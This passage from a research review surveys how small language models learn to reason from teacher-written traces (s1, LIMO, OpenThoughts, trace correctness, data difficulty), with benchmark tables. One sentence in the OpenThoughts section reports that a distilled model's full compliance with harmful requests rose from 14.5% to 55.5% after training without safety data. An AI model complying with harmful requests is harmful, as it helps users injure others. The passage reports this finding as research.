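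On the medium tier, nearly all the improvement came between 100 and 1,000 traces, and the subject of those traces hardly mattered. Sun and colleagues trained seven more students, each on 1,000 traces from a single field such as algebra, geometry or number theory, and all of them scored between 87% and 93% on medium problems. The student trained only on calculus scored 91.6%, although AIME problems don't require calculus. It must have learned something more general than how to solve one type of problem, probably the habit of reasoning at length and checking its work.

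The source of the traces mattered much more. The original s1, trained on Gemini's traces, scored 58.8% on the medium tier, while s1.1, trained on R1's traces for the same questions, scored 91.3%. Students trained on the shortest R1 traces also fell below Sun and colleagues' 90% pass mark.

Progress on the hard tier was slower. Sun and colleagues describe it as logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the data adds about the same number of points:

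$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_2 N$$

where *N* is the number of traces and *b* is the gain per doubling. Between 200 and 5,000 traces, *b* is close to 10 points. After that the curve flattens. The scores at 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 traces differ by at most 4 correct answers out of 96, which is well within the noise. The public model OpenThinker, trained from the same starting model on 114,000 examples, scored 47.9%, exactly the same as the student with 5,000, though its data also covers programming, science and puzzles.

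OpenThinker2, with about a million examples, reached 64.6%, and Sun and colleagues conclude that SFT levels off at around 65% on these problems. The evidence for a ceiling is weak, because OpenThinker2 is the last result on the curve, 17 percentage points above the one before it, and nobody had trained this student model on a larger set. QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, scored 70.8%, only 6 more correct answers out of 96 than OpenThinker2.

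### Why the hard problems stay unreliable

Sun and colleagues attribute the failures on hard problems to the number of steps. If a solution needs several steps and the model gets step *i* right with probability *s<sub>i</sub>*, independently of the others, the chance of a correct solution is the product

$$\prod_i s_i$$

A model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time would solve the whole problem 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it would succeed 60% of the time. A small improvement in per-step accuracy can therefore look like a large gain on long problems, even if the model has learned no new mathematics.

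Sun and colleagues tested this on the problem they number 1. A triangle with sides 5, 9 and 10 has its corners on a circle. The tangents at two of the corners meet at a point, and a line from that point to the third corner crosses the circle again. The task is to find the distance from the third corner to this second crossing. The researchers split a solution into four sub-questions and gave each model eight attempts at each one. The table shows the percentage correct.

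| | LIMO | s1.1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-question 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Sub-question 2 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Sub-question 3 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
| Sub-question 4 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 87.5 |
| Product of the four | 19.1 | 32.8 | 87.5 |
| Whole problem | 12.5 | 37.5 | 75.0 |

The products are close to the scores on the whole problem, and with eight attempts, a single answer changes a score by 12.5 points. But most of the loss comes from the fourth sub-question, so one difficult step explains the failures about as well as many small errors adding up.

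A second example, about a tetrahedron, follows the same pattern. All three models always solved two of its three sub-questions. LIMO never solved the third, a heavy volume calculation, while s1.1 solved it in 25% of attempts and QwQ in all of them. LIMO still solved the whole problem once in eight tries, so it must have found another route or guessed. The assumption of independent steps is also doubtful for models that check their work, since they can catch an early mistake later.

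### Choosing problems or adding more

The s1 and LIMO groups both argued that a thousand well-chosen examples can replace a much larger set. Sun and colleagues tested this by using the test problems to select examples, which gave selection an unfair advantage. For each of the 12 hard problems, they searched the OpenR1 collection for the 90 most similar questions, then trained a student on the resulting set of about 1,000. The student scored 33.6% on the hard tier, 5 points more than students trained on a general mix of the same size. Doubling the general mix to 2,000 traces added 10 points.

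They also built a set from the problems least similar to the medium and hard ones. The student trained on it averaged 49.6% on the whole exam, about 6 points below those trained on the general mix but 35 above the starting model. This is some of the paper's better evidence for transfer, because close resemblance to the test can't explain most of the gain.

In the same tests, LIMO averaged 53.8%, s1.1 56.3% and the general mix 55.7%, so careful selection had no visible advantage once R1 supplied the traces. But the mix was also partly selected, because the runs in the table used long traces. Harder problems tend to have longer traces, so choosing by length resembles part of s1's procedure.

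The two groups' results conflict on whether a larger training set works better. Ye and colleagues trained the student on the 114,000 OpenThoughts examples and measured 50.2% on AIME 2024, below LIMO's 57.1%. Sun and colleagues tested OpenThinker, the public model trained on the same collection, and measured 64.2%, above LIMO's 53.8%. Ye and colleagues' version may have scored lower because its training settings suited a small set better than a large one.

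The original s1 fared worst on retesting. Sun and colleagues measured 35.8% on AIME 2024, about 20 points below the published 56.7%, and suggest that scores from a single run may be inflated. Budget forcing accounts for about 7 points of the published figure, and answering each problem only once could explain much of the remaining gap. LIMO's retested score was within 4 points of its published score, which was an average over 16 attempts. The project's page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), also reports 44.6% on AIME 2025. That exam took place in the month LIMO came out, so its problems are very unlikely to have been in the training data.

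Outside AIME, the gains were uneven. LIMO's training set contained only mathematics and no Chinese, yet Ye and colleagues measured a rise from 56.7% to 76.2% on a Chinese test of elementary mathematics. They also measured a rise from 48.0% to 66.7% on GPQA, though Sun and colleagues list a published score of only 58.1% for the same model.

The mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam are much harder than anything on AIME and also demand specialist knowledge. The students improved little on them. On exact-answer questions, the starting model scored 5.6%, LIMO 7.6% and s1.1 5.2%. On multiple-choice questions, the scores were 10.3%, 13.4% and 14.4%. Training on a thousand traces nearly quadrupled the AIME score but changed these scores by only −0.4 to 4.1 points.

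### The four hardest problems

More data made no difference on the extremely hard tier, where the only success in the table was one correct answer in 128 attempts by the students trained on 1,000 traces. Since the students could at best learn what R1 did, Sun and colleagues studied how R1 failed.

In one of the four problems, each corner of a regular octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place that was red. Such a rotation always exists with three or fewer blue corners and never with five or more, so only the 70 colourings with exactly four blue corners need checking. The probability is 115/256.

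R1 organised its count by angle of rotation instead, which meant correcting for overlaps between many sets of colourings. It wrote that this was becoming complex but kept going, and eventually answered 41/256. R1 could correctly count the colourings with four blue corners when the researchers asked only about those, so it had the necessary skill but used a poor strategy.

Sun and colleagues found that students trained on different fields solved the medium problems in much the same way as R1. They doubt that SFT alone can teach a student to find unusual solutions. Using verified traces is unlikely to help, because the filter keeps the problems that R1's usual strategies solved.

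The zero on this tier describes R1's students in early 2025, and newer small students such as CHIMERA's do far better on AIME.

### New ability or greater reliability

If s1 and LIMO only activated an existing ability, the starting model should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts. Coverage, which gives a first indication, rose from 33% without training to 83% with 2,000 traces, then stayed between 77% and 83% up to 20,000, while accuracy on the hard tier climbed from 38.5% to about 50%. So the traces beyond the first 2,000 mostly made the student more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

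Sun and colleagues argue that a student trained on 1,000 traces can potentially solve as many problems as R1, because their geometry-trained student matched R1's coverage of 90%. But that student had 32 attempts per problem, while R1 had 8.

Eight attempts are also too few to tell whether the starting model lacked an ability or rarely used it. A model that solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt solves it at least once in *k* attempts with probability

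$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

For a problem with a 1% success rate, that is 8% in 8 attempts and 92% in 256.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models up to 1,024 attempts per problem, mainly to study reinforcement learning. Models trained that way did better than their base models with a single attempt but worse when both had many attempts. On a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but left them unable to solve some problems they had rarely solved before.

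Distillation gave a different result. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the student that DeepSeek had trained from it by distillation, and the student stayed clearly ahead at every number of attempts. They take this as evidence that a teacher can add reasoning patterns the base model lacks.

One objection to such tests is that each AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues took the AIME problems that the base model solved in under 5% of attempts and read the solutions that reached the right answer. Of six problems they could judge, five had at least one solution with valid reasoning.

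Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, replied that the comparison doesn't show what the student gained, because R1's 800,000 examples could have taught it new mathematics as well as a new way of reasoning. To separate the two, they gave Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 256 attempts at each of 7,500 competition problems and removed the problems it never solved. A larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, then wrote traces for the rest, and they fine-tuned the small model on up to four correct traces per problem.

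Average accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60% to 68%, but when the models were given many attempts, the base model caught up with the student and then overtook it. DeepSeek's distilled student of the same size stayed ahead of the base model. On AIME 2025 it solved 70.0% of the problems in 256 attempts, while the base model solved 56.7%. Kim and colleagues doubled the base model's attempts to 512, but it solved no more problems. They conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only if it adds new knowledge.

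A model can have a higher average but lower coverage than another, as Kim and colleagues show with an example of three problems. One model solves two of the problems 90% of the time and the third 0.3% of the time, while another solves each problem half the time. The first has the higher average, 60% against 50%. Over 256 attempts, though, the first model's expected coverage is 85% of the problems, while the second is almost certain to solve all three.

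Their student also failed every attempt at 7 of the 18 problems that the base model had solved between 1 and 4 times in 256 attempts. DeepSeek's student failed every attempt at 2 of them. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, since a model with a true success rate of 1 in 256 fails all 256 attempts 37% of the time.

"New knowledge" is also only one possible explanation for the gap. DeepSeek's set was more than 25 times as large, covered several subjects and included problems that the base model couldn't solve, and any of these differences could have raised coverage. The s1 and LIMO groups removed problems that their student or a similar model could solve, the opposite of Kim and colleagues' selection. With only 817 examples, LIMO's coverage on AIME 2024 rose far above the starting model's. This result fits the idea that difficult training problems extend what a student can solve,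 which doesn't require much new knowledge.

Researchers also still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can if the training follows a curriculum. For distillation, the test by Xu and colleagues provides evidence of greater reliability on rarely solved problems but does not settle whether models gain new abilities.

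## OpenThoughts: which choices in building the data matter

The s1 and LIMO groups applied several selection rules at once, so their results don't show which rules helped. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to test the choices in building a distillation dataset one at a time. The choice of problems made the largest difference, and the choice of teacher also mattered. Checking the teacher's answers, a standard step for DeepSeek and many others, brought almost no benefit.

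### Six stages, tested in order

For each option, Guha and colleagues built a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and averaged the student's scores on eight tests in mathematics, programming and science. R1 generated the traces except when they were comparing teachers. They ran the stages separately for each subject, and began each new stage with the best option from the last one or a nearly equal option that was easier to scale up.

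The table gives the difference each choice made, in percentage points, on tests in the same subject as the training data.

| Stage | Comparison | Programming | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem source | Top-ranked source against bottom-ranked | +18.3 | +20.2 | +22.1 |
| Mixing | Best one or two sources against 16 | +6.5 | +9.8 | +4.5 |
| Filtering problems | Top-ranked filter against random choice | −0.9 | +9.4 | +6.3 |
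| Answers per problem | 16 against 1 | −0.6 | −2.4 | +2.2 |
| Filtering answers | Check by a GPT model against random choice | +0.4 | −3.4 | −2.4 |
| Teacher | QwQ-32B against R1 | +2.3 | +6.8 | −1.0 |

The same student model's scores vary enough between evaluations to explain differences of about 1.5 points in programming and 3 points in the other subjects. Variation between training runs adds to this.

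The researchers compared 27 sources of programming problems, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science. Problems written by people were not consistently better or worse than problems written by models. In mathematics, students averaged 58.8% when trained on the model-written OpenMath-2-Math and 58.5% when trained on the human-written NuminaMath. Small sources were at a disadvantage because the researchers repeated their problems to reach 31,600 examples.

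Combining many sources lowered scores, which Guha and colleagues take as evidence that quality matters more than diversity. But each added source ranked lower than the ones before it, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of quality. Guha and colleagues also ranked the sources by the scores of the student models trained on them, which favours problems that resemble the tests.

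OpenThoughts filtered mathematics and science problems by having GPT-4.1-mini answer each one and keeping those with the longest answers. For programming, it kept the problems that GPT-4o-mini rated most difficult. The programming filter raised the student model's average over all eight tests by 3.3 points, but the programming scores didn't improve. The whole gain came from the mathematics and science tests, even though that student had trained only on programming problems.

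Taking 16 answers per problem while keeping the dataset the same size cut the number of different problems from 31,600 to about 2,000. Scores changed little, so the researchers could later expand their data sixteenfold without looking for new problems.

To test answer filtering, OpenThoughts generated 63,200 answers and tried nine ways of choosing half of them, including a check by a GPT model and a majority vote among the teacher's attempts. In every subject, training on all 63,200 worked about as well as the best filter or better, so the final design doesn't filter answers.

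Guha and colleagues describe QwQ-32B as a weaker model than R1 but a better teacher. They measured it as weaker in science (65.0% against 73.7% on GPQA-Diamond) but slightly stronger in mathematics (78.3% against 76.0% on AIME 2024), where it also had its largest advantage as a teacher. Their results therefore don't establish that weaker models teach better. Later work with eleven teachers tests that question more thoroughly.

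### Training on one subject and testing on another

Because each student in these experiments trained on a single subject, the results also measure transfer between subjects. The table gives average scores in percent for students trained on 31,600 traces from QwQ-32B.

| Training subject | Programming tests | Mathematics tests | Science tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 46.3 | 29.3 |
| Programming | 29.5 | 58.7 | 44.6 |
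| Mathematics | 10.9 | 71.6 | 53.2 |
| Science | 10.1 | 62.1 | 48.0 |

Mathematics traces raised the science scores more than science traces did. This may be partly because one of the two science tests, JEEBench, comes from an Indian engineering entrance exam that includes mathematics. Some of the gain may also come from learning to state an answer in the expected form, since the untrained student scored 24.6% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options gives 25%.

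Training the student on either of the other subjects lowered its programming scores. Format is a likely cause here too, because the evaluation program marks code as wrong if it lacks the usual markers around it. Another teacher, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, scored under 4% on every programming test for this reason.

Transfer between subjects also disappeared once the student had training data in the tested subject. Two students trained only on programming scored 47.3% and 36.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test. When Guha and colleagues added the same science traces to each programming set, both students scored 52.7%.

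### The final model

The final dataset has 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. QwQ-32B generated all the traces. The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 69.0% on AIME 2024 and 90.0% on MATH500. It averaged 55.3% over twelve tests, compared with 42.9% for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student and 24.0% for the starting model.

Guha and colleagues set aside four tests until they had finished designing the dataset: AIME 2025, the February 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), newer LiveCodeBench problems, and 512 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The table shows scores on these and on GPQA-Diamond, which they had used while designing the dataset. AceReason and Skywork-OR1 are versions of DeepSeek's student that other developers trained further with reinforcement learning.

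| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | HLE | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (start) | 8.0 | 2.0 | 16.3 | 12.7 | 24.6 |
| **OpenThinker3-7B** | 53.3 | 42.7 | 51.7 | 10.2 | 53.7 |
| DeepSeek's 7B student | 38.0 | 25.0 | 34.5 | 12.4 | 33.2 |
| AceReason | 50.7 | 33.3 | 44.3 | 10.9 | 52.9 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 47.3 | 32.7 | 43.8 | 10.7 | 50.2 |
| QwQ-32B (teacher) | 62.7 | 47.7 | 67.2 | 10.3 | 65.0 |

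OpenThinker3 beats DeepSeek's student model by 15 to 18 points on AIME, HMMT and LiveCodeBench, which indicates that the researchers did more than fit their data to particular test questions. But these tests closely resemble the ones that guided the design, so the results are weaker evidence of transfer to other kinds of problem.

The 20.5-point lead on GPQA-Diamond is almost certainly too large. Elsewhere in the paper, DeepSeek's student model averages 48.8% over 43 runs, close to the 49.1% that DeepSeek reported. With that average, the lead would be about 5 points.

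The student didn't improve on Humanity's Last Exam, the test that differs most from the training data. The student's score fell by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance on a test of 512 questions. The teacher scored only 10.3%, so its traces were little help on these questions.

In the table, AceReason's reinforcement learning raised the scores of DeepSeek's R1-distilled student by 12.7 points on AIME 2025 and 8.3 on HMMT. OpenThinker3 scored higher than AceReason on both without any reinforcement learning, although it started from a different Qwen model. At this size, in mid-2025, training on a better set of traces worked at least as well as adding reinforcement learning to a model trained on an older set.

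Guha and colleagues also gave distilled models several versions of a simple logic puzzle, all with the same solution structure. The first OpenThinker-32B solved two versions almost every time and another almost never. In a separate safety test, the rate of full compliance with harmful requests rose from 14.5% for the starting model to 55.5% for OpenThinker3, whose training data included no safety examples.

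### What the student learns from a trace

If checking the answers matters so little, correctness can't be all that makes a trace useful. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) investigated this by damaging 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview in controlled ways and training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. For one comparison, they used the same number of traces with wrong final answers. The average in the table also covers AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, an easier competition with 40 problems.

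| Training traces | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 47.6 | 54.2 |
| Correct | 89.2 | 58.5 | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 88.6 | 56.1 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 85.6 | 54.8 | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 5.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8 | 49.1 | 56.1 |
| All steps swapped for steps from other traces | 77.0 | 41.1 | 44.5 |

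(Li and colleagues print an average of 56.7 for the untrained model, but its four scores average 54.2.)

Training on wrong answers lowered scores by 3.2 points on average, and most of that drop comes from three AIME problems. Training on shuffled steps lowered them by 10 points, with clear losses on the two larger tests. The student trained on shuffled steps still wrote long answers, but it had not learned when to use the phrases of self-correction. Over 92% of its answers opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

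Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content doesn't, but their results don't support a claim that strong. When they corrupted every digit, the student could barely solve anything. A trace with a wrong final answer may also contain mostly correct steps, and the problems that the teacher got wrong were probably harder, which may have offset some of the harm from training on wrong answers.

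The length of the reasoning traces also matters. When Guha and colleagues removed self-reflection from their traces, the average length fell from about 11,600 tokens to 330, and the student's average score fell from 51.4% to 26.3%. When Li and colleagues removed only the sentences containing words such as "wait", the score fell by 3.3 points, so the drop in the OpenThoughts experiment probably came from the amount of reasoning removed along with those phrases. Training on the short solutions supplied with NuminaMath lowered all four of their scores.

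Not every part of a long trace is necessary, though. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, cut about 20% of the text from the middle of OpenThoughts traces. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on the shortened traces averaged 67.5% on three tests, compared with 65.8% for one trained on the complete traces. The gain is small, but the cut evidently did no harm.

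### Familiar text and correct text

Another explanation is that students learn more easily from text that resembles their own. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compares, as training data, correct solutions written by people with correct and incorrect ones written by Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google. The table gives percentage scores for the smallest Gemma student, which has 2 billion parameters. MBPP consists of short Python tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target, and no human-written solutions are available.

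| Test | Human, correct | Teacher, wrong | Teacher, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| GSM8K | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| MBPP | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Countdown | – | 16 | 36 |

Students trained on the teacher's solutions, even wrong ones, did better than those trained on correct human solutions. Chandra and colleagues attribute this partly to the lower surprisal of the teacher's solutions, meaning that the student could predict their text more accurately. On MATH, the student's average loss per token at the start of training was 0.86 on human solutions and 0.57 to 0.58 on the teacher's. A 9-billion-parameter student scored 30% on MATH500 after training on human solutions, 34% with the teacher's own correct solutions, and 37% with human solutions that the teacher had paraphrased.

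The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Paraphrasing made the text only slightly more predictable to the model (perplexity fell from 4.00 to 3.87), which seems too little to explain 7 points. The paraphrases may simply have been clearer. Chandra and colleagues also report the highest test score reached during each training run, which can exaggerate small differences.

Their own experiment with deliberately flawed solutions also shows that familiarity can only partly replace correctness. The teacher wrote solutions full of invented formulas, which were about as predictable to the student as the teacher's normal solutions. A student trained only on the flawed solutions scored 8% on MATH500, down from 12% before training. When a quarter of the solutions were flawed and the rest correct, the score was 18%, compared with 23% when all the solutions had correct answers.

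### When checking answers is worth it

The case for using verified traces is strongest when a solution with a wrong answer contains little worth learning. In Countdown, the answer is the whole chain of calculations, and student models trained on correct solutions scored 16 to 20 points higher than those trained on wrong ones. In mathematics, though, a single slip can make the answer wrong even when the rest of the reasoning is sound. Chandra and colleagues inspected ten Gemma-2-27B solutions with wrong answers and ten with correct answers. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor errors, while four of those with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. In one of the flawed solutions, the model double-counted the ways to choose a set of courses but still got the correct total, 9.

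A trace can also be badly written even when its final answer is correct. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, students scored 16.2 points lower on MATH500 when the teacher was shown the answer, mostly because of traces that stated the answer early instead of deriving it.

Filtering for correct answers also removes a larger share of the traces on hard problems than on easy ones. On problems that GPT-4o-mini had sorted by difficulty, R1 was right more than 75% of the time at the easiest level and less than 57% at the hardest. The filter would therefore discard more than 43% of the traces on the hardest problems, and the OpenThoughts experiments suggest these problems are among the most useful.

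The effect of verification may depend on the student's size. When Guha and colleagues retrained their first OpenThinker models without verification, the 32-billion-parameter model's average fell from 64.5% to 62.1%, while the 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 41.9% to 45.0%. In *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), students also did better when trained on unfiltered traces, but the paper cites earlier work by Lippmann and Yang in which students trained on correct traces did better than those trained on incorrect ones written in the same style.

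Correctness may still matter despite these results. The main OpenThoughts comparison used a GPT model to judge answers instead of checking them against known ones, so the filter made mistakes. Checking answers seems to change scores by only a few points in either direction when a strong teacher writes long mathematics traces, but it can matter much more with a weak teacher or a task like Countdown.

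### Small models in late 2026

The best small models now come close to large ones on competition mathematics. VibeThinker-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Sina, matches DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 on AIME 2026, according to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*. Those models have 200 to 333 times as many parameters. ProPakistani's *Tiny AI Model Humiliates Major Rivals From Google, OpenAI, Claude* lists Sina's results, including 91.4% on AIME 2025 and 89.3% on HMMT 2025. On AIME 2026 the model scored 94.3%, or 97.1% with extra computation at test time. These scores are for the finished model, so they can't be used to determine how much of its performance comes from training on a teacher's traces.

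Wizwand's leaderboard *Mathematical Reasoning on HMMT '26 Feb* lists scores of 71.6% for ZAYA1-8B and 79.3% for a Qwen model ten times its size. It doesn't show how much either model learned from a teacher model.

Scores on knowledge-heavy tests are much lower than on AIME. Zhu and colleagues' CHIMERA student did far better on AIME 2026 than on Humanity's Last Exam. In *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026), a model fine-tuned on reasoning traces scored 83% to 90% on the last three AIME exams, 68.7% on GPQA-Diamond and 6.9% on Humanity's Last Exam. A further training stage raised its GPQA-Diamond score to 74.2% and its Humanity's Last Exam score to 7.6%. For comparison, the large open models listed in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) score 97% to 99% on AIME 2026, 87% to 94% on GPQA-Diamond and 27% to 47% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools.

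This pattern fits the VibeThinker developers' view that reasoning can be compressed into a small model but factual knowledge can't. However, strong models already score near the maximum on AIME, and Humanity's Last Exam requires difficult reasoning as well as knowledge. Comparing a student with its own teacher is fairer. OpenThinker3 reached 85% of its teacher QwQ-32B's score on AIME 2025 and 90% on HMMT. On GPQA-Diamond, it reached 72% after subtracting the 25% expected from guessing. Science lags behind mathematics, but by much less than one would infer from the scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

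Answer format can also distort results on that exam. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that its 30-billion-parameter model gained 6 to 7 points, mostly on mathematics questions, when it was asked to answer in the format used in its mathematics training. That gain is several times what CHIMERA's student gained on the exam from training.

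## Training on easier problems and testing on harder ones

A filter for correct answers discards many of the teacher's traces on the hardest problems. Researchers disagree about whether students can make up for this loss by training on easier problems. In the most detailed experiments, training on easy problems helps mainly on other fairly easy problems, and the best difficulty to train on rises with the amount of data.

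### The case for easy data

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, wanted to know how to train models on questions that people themselves struggle to answer. They gave models only easy questions, tested them on hard ones, and calculated how much of the benefit of hard training data the easy data had recovered:

$$\frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Untrained}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Untrained}}$$

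All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. If a model scores 40% untrained, 48% with easy data and 50% with hard data, easy data has recovered 80% of the benefit.

The researchers used four sets of questions, including school and college science and GSM8K, and sorted them by school grade, number of reasoning steps and five other measures. With Llama-2-70B, easy data recovered between 70% and 100% of the benefit of using hard data. In the main experiments, the researchers put eight or ten questions with answers in the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. When they did train, they used only 160 examples. The answers came with the datasets, not from a teacher model.

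Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, since ten school questions can't teach it college physics. The effect weakened as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college science questions, the share of the gain recovered was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. Fine-tuning on GSM8K problems with two or three steps also carried over less well to problems with six or more. The share recovered doesn't measure the size of the benefit, since recovering all of a one-point gain adds only one point.

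In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) describe other studies that reached different conclusions. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, found that models improved most on questions about as difficult as those they had trained on. In reinforcement learning, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues (2024) found that training on easy tasks alone could beat training on all of them, while Pikus and colleagues (2025) got their best results from the hardest examples. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, small models trained only on the easier mathematics problems did as well at every difficulty level as models trained on the full set, with about 45% of the training steps.

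### Measuring difficulty with thousands of models

These studies define "hard" differently. Some use school grades or the length of a question, and others use the errors of a few models. Kordi and colleagues instead collected results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that tested open models on a fixed set of benchmarks. They had answers from between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each dataset.

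They turned these answers into difficulty scores with the Rasch formula, which comes from educational testing:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *β* is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. A fitting program finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain which models got which questions right.

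If every model has answered every question, this formula ranks the questions in the same order as counting how many models missed each one. The method's strength therefore comes more from the number of models than from the formula. The order is also very stable. Fitting the formula to a random quarter of the models gave almost the same ranking, and two newer Qwen3 models left out of the fit also did worse on the questions ranked as harder.

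The ranking has little to do with what people find difficult. One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It falls in the hardest tenth of its dataset, and Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B both get it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harmful effects of dams falls in the easiest tenth.

### Training on one difficulty level at a time

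Kordi and colleagues sorted each of six datasets into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. The datasets were GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, the hardest level of MATH, Big-Bench Hard, ARC (school science) and MuSR (puzzles based on long stories). They fine-tuned seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 instruct models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine.

Gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank as the difficulty gap grew. On MMLU-Pro, students trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins, but their scores fell quickly on the harder half of the questions. Across the datasets, a large enough gap in either direction could leave a student scoring lower than before training. On Big-Bench Hard, for example, training on the hardest questions made students worse at easy ones. On ARC, students gained almost nothing at any difficulty level. On GSM8K, the Qwen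 students made moderate gains across difficulty levels, but the Llama students didn't make most of these gains. Larger students scored higher, but their gains didn't carry over to other difficulty levels any better.

A teacher model wrote training answers for only one of the six datasets, MATH. Fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with MATH made every student much worse, so Kordi and colleagues sampled new ones from Qwen2.5-14B for the Qwen students and from Llama-3.1-8B for the Llama students, and kept those with correct answers. The largest student in each family therefore trained on solutions sampled from the same model. Problems with no correct sampled solution kept their original ones, so the hardest MATH bins probably contained more of the supplied solutions that had made students worse. For the other five datasets, students trained on the supplied answers, which were often a single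 letter or a short phrase.

The study is a weak guide to distillation with long traces because students could generate at most 256 tokens at test time, far too few for a long trace. The training sets were also small, with bins of 76 to 132 questions in four of the six datasets. In the AIME experiments, a student trained on 100 traces got worse even on easy problems.

Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overestimated transfer because human measures of difficulty don't separate the questions that models usually get right from those they usually get wrong. This can't fully explain the disagreement with Hase and colleagues, who also tried a measure based on model errors and got similar results.

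A likelier reason is that the two groups measured different things. Hase and colleagues compared easy data with hard data, while Kordi and colleagues compared each student's scores before and after training. Hase's group found easy and hard examples equally useful on ARC, which is compatible with Kordi's group finding that neither helped. Hase's group also worked mainly with a base model, which can gain a lot from a few examples of how to answer, whereas Kordi's group started from instruct models that had already learned how to answer. Fine-tuning can also erase things a model has learned, which putting examples in a prompt can't do.

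### The best difficulty depends on the amount of data

*Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments much closer to ordinary distillation. The researchers split each of three datasets of teacher-written traces into thirds by trace length, treating the longest traces as the hardest, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each third. The table shows the students' scores in percent.

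| Training data | Test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math, 94,000 traces | MATH500 | 61.1 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| OpenMath, 200,000 traces | MATH500 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| OpenScience, 200,000 traces | MMLU | 53.4 | 53.0 | 41.2 |

Medium problems were clearly best in OpenR1-Math. The differences in OpenMath were small enough to be mostly noise. In OpenScience, the easy and medium thirds were about equal, while the hard third was 12 points worse. The table leaves out the students' scores before training.

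The three datasets seem to support three different rules for choosing problems. Liu and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference, and tested this by removing a tenth of OpenR1-Math at different training-set sizes. Removing the longest traces helped when the set was small and hurt when it was large. Removing the shortest traces made little difference in small sets but helped in large ones.

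They then sorted OpenMath traces into seven ranges of length, from under 1,000 tokens to between 16,000 and 20,000, and trained students on 1,000 to 128,000 traces from a single range. For any fixed number of traces, the average score on three mathematics tests rose with difficulty, peaked and then fell. With more traces, the peak moved towards harder problems. The gains from adding easy traces levelled off sooner than the gains from adding hard ones. The pattern was similar for Llama-3.2-3B and for science data. A 7-billion-parameter student benefited from a wider range of difficulty than the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

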